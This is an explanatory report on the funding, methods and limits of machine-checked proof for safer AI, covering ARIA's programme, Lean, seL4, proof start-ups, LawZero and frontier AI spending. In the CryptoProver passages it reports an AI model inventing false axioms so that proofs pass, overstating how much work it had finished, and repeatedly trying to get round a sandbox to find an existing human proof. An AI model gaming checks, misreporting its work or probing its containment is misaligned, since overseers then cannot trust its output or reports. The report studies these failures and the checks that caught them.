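Access to AI explains why ARIA dropped the demonstrations on physical systems better than the speed of AI progress alone, since better AI should have made them easier. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI, in which customers would get controllers with guarantees instead of a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that the most dangerous systems might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a proof about a grid's controller won't stop somebody else from using AI to attack the grid. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and software projects produce them faster than physical ones.

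The original plan also depended on international politics. Dalrymple modelled AI development as a game between rivals who could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his model, they would have good reason to agree if these systems could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He estimated that the prevailing view in 2024 was 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would shift it to 13 years and 6%. Ammann's other reason for changing course is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers now seems less likely.

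ARIA was therefore wrong, or at least too hopeful, about how fast AI would improve, who would have access to it and whether countries would cooperate. None of these mistakes is evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested one on a real system, so the objections about world models and specifications are about as strong as they were in 2024. The objection about cost is weaker for software because AI has become better at writing proofs.

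The new plan assumes that people can rely on AI agents to help draft the specifications and world models. A checker will catch a false proof, but a subtle mistake in these drafts could pass unnoticed. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Proofs for critical software

It is easier to prove things about software than about a power grid, because much of what matters about a program happens inside the computer. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. HACMS built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

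Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Ammann argues that finding and fixing bugs one at a time isn't enough, because AI helps attackers find them about as much as it helps defenders, and defenders also need time to install each fix.

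In May 2026 ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of cybersecurity work. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, each team building verified software could receive £2.5–3.5 million, and a separate team would get £2–3 million to attack that software. The builders work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers test the results of each cycle. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

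These projects count towards the proof route because they use AI to produce software with machine-checked proofs. If they succeed, they will be strong evidence that AI can make such proofs affordable for software that many people depend on. They will be much weaker evidence on whether anyone can model the weather or human behaviour well enough to guarantee a grid's safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

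ARIA still gives the budget as £59 million, but the amounts it has published account for almost all of that. The calls for theory, infrastructure and interfaces, the £18 million that moved to tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £57.7 million. That leaves £1.3 million for the six social science teams, the nine application projects and the teams that wrote proposals for the cancelled award. Innovate UK Business Connect also lists a further call that offers new cybersecurity teams £2.5–3.5 million each. Either ARIA has spent less than it offered in some areas, or the budget has grown. Ammann dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, a little shorter than the four years ARIA announced. Over that period, £59 million would be about £17 million a year.

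## Company and donor money for machine-checked proof

Private investors have put far more money into machine-checked proof than ARIA has. Seven start-ups have disclosed about $611 million in total funding, more than $400 million of it since November 2025, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI now produce such proofs themselves. Some proof work that took a team months or years now takes weeks or hours. But these proofs are about theorems and programs, and hardly any of the money pays for proofs about an AI.

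### How an AI works with a proof checker

Most of these companies use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura invented it at Microsoft more than a decade ago. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

Before an AI can prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone has to define an even number as 2 times some whole number. The AI can then assume that *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, and it has to find a whole number *m* for which *a* + *b* = 2*m*. If it tries *m* = *jk*, Lean returns an error, because 2*j* + 2*k* isn't always equal to 2*jk* (if *j* and *k* are both 1, the first is 4 and the second is 2). The AI uses the error to try again, this time with *m* = *j* + *k*. That works by ordinary arithmetic, and the kernel accepts the proof.

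As in ARIA's gatekeeper design, it doesn't matter whether the AI understood the problem or guessed. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 in a minute. Proofs are likewise easier to check than to find. Unless the kernel has a bug, a confused or dishonest AI can waste computing time but can't get a false step accepted.

Lean is also useful for training AI. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the trial-and-error learning method previously used to master chess and Go. The method needs a reliable signal of success, and Lean gives one for every attempted proof. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* explains that other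 AI systems write their proofs in ordinary language, so human experts have to check them.

A worthless proof can still get past the kernel. One way is to add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the AI added the axiom that every number is even, the claim above would follow immediately. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who checks can easily catch this. A misleading statement is harder to catch. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so one can prove in Lean that 1/*x* = 0 has a solution, which is false in ordinary mathematics.

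### What a proof used to cost

The usual baseline is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took so long that Ammann used it to show why verification was rare. This type of kernel controls a computer's memory and processor and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to about 200,000 lines, or 27 for each line of C covered.

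The whole project took about 25 person-years. In slides, Heiser (2009) attributes 12 of them to proving the kernel correct, 10 to building general tools and methods for the proof, and 2 to the design. The project therefore verified 300 lines per person-year overall, or 625 counting only the work on the kernel proof. Heiser estimated that repeating the verification with the finished tools would take 6 person-years, so half the work on the kernel proof, and all the work on the tools, was needed only because this was the first time.

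Heiser put the cost at $6 million, or $800 per verified line. The microkerneldude blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives less than $400 per line for design, code and proof, excluding the one-off tools. The figures agree fairly well, since subtracting the 10 person-years of tool-building leaves $3.6 million, or about $390 for each of the 9,300 lines.

This money paid for verification that found 460 bugs in seL4, on top of the 16 that testing had found. About 160 of the 460 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification, the document that was supposed to define correct behaviour. The team found the specification bugs because people spent years working closely with that document, and an AI that proves whatever it is given might not find as many.

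### How much AI has reduced the cost

In mid-2025 the best AI model completed only 3.6% of the proofs in one benchmark of Lean code, according to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Newer systems do much better on seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports proofs of 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% for earlier work, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark. But people had already divided the seL4 proof into thousands of separate theorems, which was a large part of the original work.

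*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of verifying a whole library. It describes how an AI system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, an encryption library in the messaging app Signal. Three people had previously taken five months to verify the library by hand. CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and used $466.99 worth of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its proof was less than half as long as the human one, and only 88 of its 196 proof functions had a counterpart in the human proof, so it wasn't a copy.

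If all three people worked full time, they spent 1.25 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, that is $125,000, or about 270 times what the AI cost. This ratio greatly overstates the AI's advantage, because people had already written the contracts (the specifications for the library's public functions) and a trusted library of mathematical facts, and had set the order for tackling the modules. Sun and colleagues say that the two efforts aren't directly comparable. They also chose which library to verify partly because it had a human proof for comparison, and they tuned the system on that library. Two of them, Chuyue Sun and Clark Barrett, belong to a start-up that sells this kind of work.

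Their first attempt failed. It ran for 52.2 hours and cost $1,452, and the AI reported that it had finished 97.1% of the work. Human auditors found that 11 of the proofs depended on axioms the AI had invented, and that 10 of these axioms were false. One stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve, which would make it trivial to prove that the compression code works. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

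The instructions prohibited adding axioms, but nothing enforced this. The only rule enforced by an automatic check, a ban on changing the specification, held throughout. The finished system has eight such checks, including one that rejects any work that adds an axiom. With a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 false or unsupported claims for $45. Running Claude Fable 5 on the library without the checks and other tools cost $1,117.17, and its output described the work as finished while seven errors remained.

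CryptoProver uses Verus, a checker for Rust programs that relies on a large automatic solver. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) have AI agents write proofs that Lean's kernel checks. The work needed 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or 14 lines of proof per line of code, about half the ratio for seL4. Experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards.

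Savings are much smaller when people have to work out new ideas during the proof. Lean (2026), a set of slides from the language's developers, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for a smart-contract language with help from Claude. He took 27 working days, about four or five times as fast as the five to six months estimated without AI. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude wrote a 1,938-line proof in Isabelle, the language of the seL4 proof, for $139. At 7 cents a line, seL4's 200,000 lines would cost about $14,000, excluding human feedback and assuming someone already knows what those lines need to prove.

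*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes moving a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks with coding agents working in parallel. The original took six years, but the agents had its finished proof to follow, and porting a proof is easier than writing one.

### The start-ups

Harmonic, which Robinhood's chief executive Vlad Tenev co-founded, has raised the most money. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports a $120 million round in November 2025, and Inc. Russia puts Harmonic's total at $295 million. Its AI, Aristotle, began with mathematics, and in October 2026 the company extended it to C programs and chip designs written in Verilog.

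Axiom Math also began with mathematics. It raised $200 million in March 2026, when it was a year old and had about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Investors valued it at $1.6 billion. In November Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read.

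&Truth, the start-up where Sun and Barrett work, starts with software. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that it raised the money in October 2026 from investors it described only as AI-safety and venture-capital leaders. Theorem, which also concentrates on checking software, has $6 million in funding, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*. Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million in November from backers including the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026).

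Two more companies want to prove other kinds of output correct. Pramaana Labs (2026) is translating tax law, medical protocols and financial regulations into a formal language so that its AI can attach a proof to each answer. Lanyon AI (2026) generates scientific code and its proof together from one specification, which it says ensures that the proof describes the actual code. Both descriptions come from the companies' funding announcements.

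| Company | Disclosed funding | What it aims to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million in total, including $120 million in November 2025 | Mathematics, software and chip designs |
| Axiom Math | $200 million (March 2026) | Mathematics, then software |
| &Truth | $70 million (October 2026) | Software |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million (June 2026) | Answers about tax, law, health and finance |
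| Lanyon AI | $10.6 million (August 2026) | Scientific and engineering code |
| Theorem | $6 million | Software |
| Sequent | $2.2 million (November 2026) | Software |
| Total | About $611 million | |

The total is money raised, not yearly spending. It leaves out any earlier rounds except Harmonic's, as well as start-ups with no figure here, such as Logical Intelligence. Harmonic and Axiom, whose first product was mathematics, account for 81% of the total.

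### Public money and donations

DARPA paid for verified software long before the start-ups existed, including the helicopter software in HACMS. Its PROVERS programme aims to make formal verification usable by ordinary software engineers. Its Exponentiating Mathematics programme, announced in 2025, funds AI intended to help mathematicians break problems into smaller steps and prove them. DARPA also partly funded CryptoProver. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the contract but don't give its value, and this comparison includes no sum for DARPA.

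The AI for Math Fund, which the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy runs with the trading firm XTX Markets, is the clearest example of donated money. In September 2025 it awarded $18 million to 29 projects. The average grant was about $620,000, nearly four times ARIA's average theory grant but less than a hundredth of what &Truth raised. Much of the fund's work is tools, data and formalised mathematics that anyone can use.

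Public goods of this kind matter more than their budgets suggest. Sun and colleagues took their contracts from the human proof of curve25519-dalek and compared their results against it. That proof came from a project of the Beneficial AI Foundation, another non-profit. Tegmark (2026) describes the foundation's plan to verify more of Signal's code in stages, starting with the protocols and individual functions before connecting the two, but gives no budget. A company can build on such work without paying for it, so a comparison of funding will make the company's money look more productive than it was.

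### LawZero's different guarantee

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

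Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a folder of old files. Based on what it can see, the guardrail assigns a 95% chance that the folder is a duplicate, so deleting it would be harmless, and a 5% chance that it holds the only copy, in which case deletion would do harm 90% of the time. The probability of harm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

With a formal proof, someone would instead specify that at least one copy of every file must remain. The agent would have to prove that the deletion satisfies this, given a list of where the copies are. If the list is right, the deletion can't lose a file. LawZero's approach doesn't need such a list or such an exact specification, which is an advantage in situations that nobody can describe completely. But its estimate depends on the accuracy of the AI that produces it. If the guardrail had given the second explanation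 a probability of 0.1%, it would have calculated a 0.09% chance of harm and allowed the deletion, and no proof checker could have detected the mistake.

LawZero is a related effort to make AI controllable, and the $611 million doesn't include its funding. LawZero's work deals more directly with what an AI does than the work of any of the seven start-ups.

### Frontier companies write proofs too

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had taken less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Metz, *Cyber Defence*). The following month it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives 719.) OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, and nobody has independently confirmed the collection as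 a whole.

The Lean proofs make that job easier, but mathematicians still have to check that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and uses the usual definitions. Mehta also notes that computer checks can go wrong. The release is strong evidence that a general AI company can produce formal proofs in bulk, but weaker evidence about how many of the 722 results are right.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified core cryptography from Signal in four weeks. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents then wrote the proofs, working from the compiled program that runs on a phone's processor, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers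 conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the program's instructions.

The agents marked about 1% of this material's 6.5 million lines for people to check. That is about 65,000 lines, roughly a third the length of the entire seL4 proof. The researchers also put two old bugs back into copies of the code, and the system proved that both copies were insecure. This is a good test because a system that had weakened its specifications to make the proofs easier might have passed the faulty versions.

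Google DeepMind's proof covers parts of the Signal protocol, not the whole app, and the company hasn't disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the job faster. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

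Frontier companies don't publish separate budgets for this work, so the total here understates what the world spends on machine-checked proof. It also understates what it cost to make proofs cheap. The $466.99 in Sun and colleagues' experiment covered the use of a general-purpose model that Anthropic had already paid to train. Spending on general-purpose models may have done more to make proofs cheap than much of the money investors and donors gave for verification. ARIA used the same reasoning when it cancelled its £18 million award.

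### How much of this is safety money

A company could ask an AI to write an encryption library and prove it correct. If the proof passes and the specification is good, the company can use the library even if the AI was trying to sabotage it. That is valuable, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. But the proof doesn't show what the AI will do on its next task, or what it did with its access to the company's computers while writing the library.

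Sun and colleagues' experiment gives a small example of how a working proof checker can accept a proof without showing whether the AI followed its instructions. When they ran the model without their gates, it tried 38 times to search the project's history, where the human proof might have been. Their sealed container blocked every attempt. If the model had found and copied the old proof, the checker would have accepted it, since a copied proof is just as valid.

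Most of the $495 million for Harmonic and Axiom has little to do with safety so far, because proving mathematical theorems does not in itself protect anyone from a dangerous AI. The investment may still help indirectly if skill at proving theorems transfers to verifying software, and Axiom says that its system, trained on mathematics, has scored well on a code verification benchmark. Funding for software proofs is more directly relevant to safety. Verified software has fewer bugs for people or AI systems to exploit, and a verified program for confining an AI would restrict it whatever its intentions were. None of the seven start-ups' funding announcements or the news reports about them describes a plan to prove how the AI itself will behave.

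Even for software, some people who know the methods well doubt how far they will reach. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof can't prevent hardware failures or users' mistakes. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Wilson sells an alternative, so his example needs some caution, but it fits the limits that Sun and colleagues list for their own result. Their proof shows that the code computes the right answers, but not that the encryption is secure or that an attacker can't learn the key by timing the program.

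Writing specifications is likely to become the main expense as proofs get cheaper. Sun and colleagues call this work "the last major human task" and expect AI to help. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications could give developers a false sense of security. Their own project supports this warning, since they found about 150 mistakes in a specification that experts had written by hand.

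## Frontier AI spending and how the amounts compare

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, up from $113 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The 2026 amount is about 340 times what the seven proof start-ups have raised in total. This spending overstates the cost of building frontier AI, because the data centres it funds also serve cloud customers and run finished AI models. Anthropic's accounts, which became public in October 2026, provide a narrower measure.

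### What the four companies plan to spend

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald. The total is $720–740 billion, up at least $80 billion from about $640 billion in January. That increase would pay for two human brain emulations at $30 billion each, which is towards the lower end of Schons's "tens of billions".

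EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total, while Business Standard and several other outlets report close to $750 billion. Some of the difference comes from changes the companies made to their forecasts in October. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and that Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. However, the Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that neither company changed its forecast.

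The rest of the difference concerns the fourth quarter. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their own forecasts leave at most $225 billion for October to December, while Business Standard gives $232 billion. The two totals differ by no more than 4%, which barely affects the comparisons below, all of which use $750 billion.

By the end of October, the companies had given only early, qualitative guidance for 2027. Bank of America estimates that the capital expenditure of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, could reach $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be 55% more than in 2026, but the bank may be counting more than these four companies, so the real growth could be smaller.

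### Why capital expenditure overstates frontier spending

A cloud business rents computers to other organisations, which may use them for payroll, hospital records or AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google's $30.7 billion. The total, about $110 billion, is more than half of the four companies' capital expenditure that quarter. Alphabet is adding servers for outside developers as well as for its own Gemini models, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

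Companies also need chips to run a model after training it. Training is a large job that ends, but every question a user asks takes additional computing. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour uses far more than a chatbot that gives one reply. Meta told investors in October that its new agent app, Muse, needs an enormous amount of computing. Amazon's forecast also covers the whole company, including its shops.

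Nobody outside these companies can say exactly how much of the $750 billion goes towards building new models. The companies may not know in advance either, since they can use the same chips to train a model one week and run models for customers the next.

The four companies' capital expenditure also leaves out most salaries and the spending of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, except where those developers rent the companies' computers. Adding the developers' costs to the $750 billion would count many machines twice. For example, if Google buys servers for $5 billion and rents them to an AI developer for $1.5 billion a year, Google records $5 billion of capital expenditure and the developer records $1.5 billion of yearly costs, but both amounts cover the same servers.

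Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so Anthropic can use an investment from Google to pay Google's cloud business. The money does pay for real servers, but adding up the investment, the cloud bill and the cost of the servers far overstates the amount of new computing.

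### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. A company has to publish this document before it can sell shares to the American public. Reuters had already seen a confidential draft. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). This was 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion.

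Anthropic also reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, but this doesn't measure what it spent. About $34 billion was an accounting charge on financing that investors can later exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $10 million on those terms and the company's value doubles, the investor's claim might be worth $20 million. The company then has to record a $10 million loss, although it has paid out no money. Without such charges, Anthropic lost a little over $8 billion.

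The $7.33 billion is a much better measure of frontier spending than the four companies' capital expenditure, because Anthropic's main business is developing and selling frontier AI. It still includes the cost of running Claude for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separates this out for two half-years, using the cost of revenue in the prospectus and its own estimate of what free users cost:

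| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training, research and internal use therefore took at least 52% of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. If the share for the whole of 2025 was between the two, Anthropic spent about $3.8–4.9 billion of its $7.33 billion on this work. That amount covers more than building new models, since internal use includes Claude writing code for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides up its compute, which it treats as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

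Figures for 2025 are already out of date. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, a third more than Anthropic spent in all of 2025.

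Part of this was the cost of getting compute quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity it contracts for years ahead, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These interim results are unaudited, and the prospectus may still change. The 2025 figures are therefore safer to compare, though they understate what Anthropic spends now.

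### Anthropic does not owe $518 billion next year

A Reuters story on Anthropic's IPO prospectus put the company's obligations for cloud services and other computing infrastructure at $518 billion, to be spent "in coming years". The Korea Times' copy of the story, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), misprints this as "in coming year". Reuters has described the amount as spending over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

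The one-year version should have looked suspicious, because it implied that Anthropic would spend about 70 times its 2025 compute bill and more than two-thirds as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft combined.

Newer filings give a larger total and a timetable. Anthropic had left its table of contractual obligations blank until 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), so journalists had been adding up individual contracts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the company's commitments at $895.4 billion. Another amendment on 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

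Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages $106 billion a year over four and a quarter years. Tom's Hardware separately estimated that the five largest contracts would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers delivered everything. The remaining $449 billion runs to 2045, at about $30 billion a year.

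Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 regardless of use, but it can leave a contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The $900.9 billion also excludes another $150–175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Like ARIA's £59 million, these commitments are not annual spending figures.

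### All the cases together

The last column of the table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each amount at $750 billion a year, or $2.05 billion a day and $86 million an hour. Sterling amounts are converted at $1.33 to the pound.

| Case | Amount | Kind of money | Period | Source | Time at $750 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation worldwide | About $30 million a year | Guess at yearly spending | Around 2026 | The 2026 memo ("low tens of millions") | 21 minutes |
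| BRAIN CONNECTS | $150 million | Commitment | Five years from 2023 | Zanichelli and colleagues | 1¾ hours |
| First mouse connectome | $100 million if all goes well | Cost estimate | About five years | Schons | 70 minutes |
| Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | $100 million | Cost estimate | Three to eight years | Schons | 70 minutes |
| Mouse emulation | $1 billion | Cost estimate | 2030s | Schons | 12 hours |
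| Human emulation | Tens of billions; $30 billion used here | Cost estimate | By the late 2040s | Schons | 15 days |
| Human Brain Project | €607 million (about $670 million) | Money received | 2013–2023 | Scientific American | 8 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million (about $78 million) | Commitment | Four years from 2024 | ARIA | 55 minutes |
| Seven proof start-ups | $611 million | Money raised | Mostly since November 2025 | Company announcements and press reports | 7 hours |
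| AI for Math Fund | $18 million | Grants awarded | September 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | 13 minutes |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $720–750 billion | Capital expenditure | 2026, partly forecast | Fitzgerald; Business Standard | About a year |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | Yearly expense | 2025 | Reuters | 3½ days |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | $12.65 billion | Yearly expense | 2025 | Reuters | 6 days |
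| Anthropic's commitments | $900.9 billion | Contracts and leases | To 2045 | Observer | 14 months |

These rows can't be added together because the Human Brain Project has ended, Schons's estimates are for unfunded work, and BRAIN CONNECTS overlaps with the worldwide figure for emulation. The table includes the Human Brain Project because no other project has raised as much money on the promise of simulating a human brain.

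### Working out the ratios

The times in the table compare the whole cost of a programme with spending that repeats every year. Over the four years of ARIA's £59 million programme, the four companies would spend $3 trillion at their 2026 rate, which is 38,000 times the programme's cost.

Comparing one year of brain emulation with one year of frontier spending avoids this problem. The result depends heavily on what counts as frontier spending:

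| Frontier measure | Amount per year | Ratio to $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | $750 billion | 25,000 to 1 |
| A tenth of that capital expenditure | $75 billion | 2,500 to 1 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 420 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | 240 to 1 |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal compute, 2025 (estimate) | $3.8–4.9 billion | 130–160 to 1 |

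The largest ratio, 25,000 to 1, is about 100 times the one for Anthropic's compute. It can fairly be used to show how small emulation is beside the AI industry, provided the reader is told that it includes cloud computing and running models for customers. The bottom row is the best available comparison of research with research, although it compares a single company with an entire field. Including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers would make that ratio several times larger if they each spend roughly as much as Anthropic.

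The share of capital expenditure that goes into building frontier models is unknown, so the second row is included as a test. The gap remains under any reasonable assumption about that share. The ratio would fall to 100 to 1 only if the share were as low as 0.4%, or $3 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone probably spent on training, research and internal use in 2025.

The comparison is also complicated by how long the purchases last. Most of the emulation money pays for work done within the year, while a data centre lasts for many years. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 lasted five years, one year's use of it would cost $150 billion, and the ratio would be 5,000 to 1. This is an underestimate because it leaves out purchases from earlier years that are still in use.

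The ratios are also growing quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic was spending $2.4 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, 80 times the figure for emulation. It estimates that the rate a year later was $11.9 billion, or about 400 times the figure for emulation if that funding stayed the same. If emulation funding had doubled over that year, the ratio would still have become two and a half times as large.

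Funding for verified AI is much closer to frontier AI spending than funding for brain emulation is. If the $611 million raised by the proof start-ups lasts three years, they will spend about $200 million a year. Frontier capital expenditure is 3,700 times that amount, and Anthropic's 2025 compute spending is 36 times that amount. However, Harmonic and Axiom raised most of the $611 million. The other five start-ups have raised about $116 million, or $39 million a year over three years, which is not much more than the world spends on brain emulation.

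At an estimated $30 billion spread over 20 years, a human brain emulation would cost $1.5 billion a year, which is 50 times what the field receives now and a fifth of what Anthropic paid for compute in 2025. A mouse connectome, at an estimated $100 million over five years, would cost $20 million a year, about what Anthropic paid for compute on an average day in 2025.

### Checking the figures for emulation and neuroscience

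All the emulation ratios depend on the 2026 memo's guess about yearly spending, which it gives without a calculation. Elsewhere its author writes that a $1 billion investment would be 10–50 times current yearly spending, which implies $20–100 million.

Judging by known programmes, $30 million is probably closer to a minimum than a midpoint. BRAIN CONNECTS alone averages that much, without counting the zebrafish project, Wellcome's equipment in Cambridge, or E11 Bio and Eon Systems, whose budgets are unknown. However, some of the committed money may never be paid, since the Harvard project seems to have lost its NIH support.

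Estimating spending from headcount gives a similar result. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and at $100,000 each they would cost up to $50 million a year, excluding equipment. Actual spending is probably between $20 million and $60 million a year. Capital expenditure would then be 12,500 to 37,500 times as large, and Anthropic's 2025 compute spending 120 to 370 times as large. The 25,000 to 1 ratio is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

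The memo's other figure, roughly $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide, is too low. The BRAIN Initiative's budget alone was larger than that in 2023. Even after the cuts, its $321 million in fiscal 2025 would be nearly two-thirds of the memo's world total, leaving $179 million for all other basic neuroscience funded by NIH and by every other country. Some of the initiative's work is closer to medicine than to basic science, but not enough to make the estimate plausible. Schons's figure of $0.8 billion a year is also too low, though by less.

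This mistake affects any argument about how much emulation could change neuroscience as a whole, but not the emulation ratios, which exclude general neuroscience. If the world spends $5 billion a year on basic neuroscience, emulation's $30 million is 0.6% of the total, not the 6% that the memo's figures imply.

### What the cases share and where they differ

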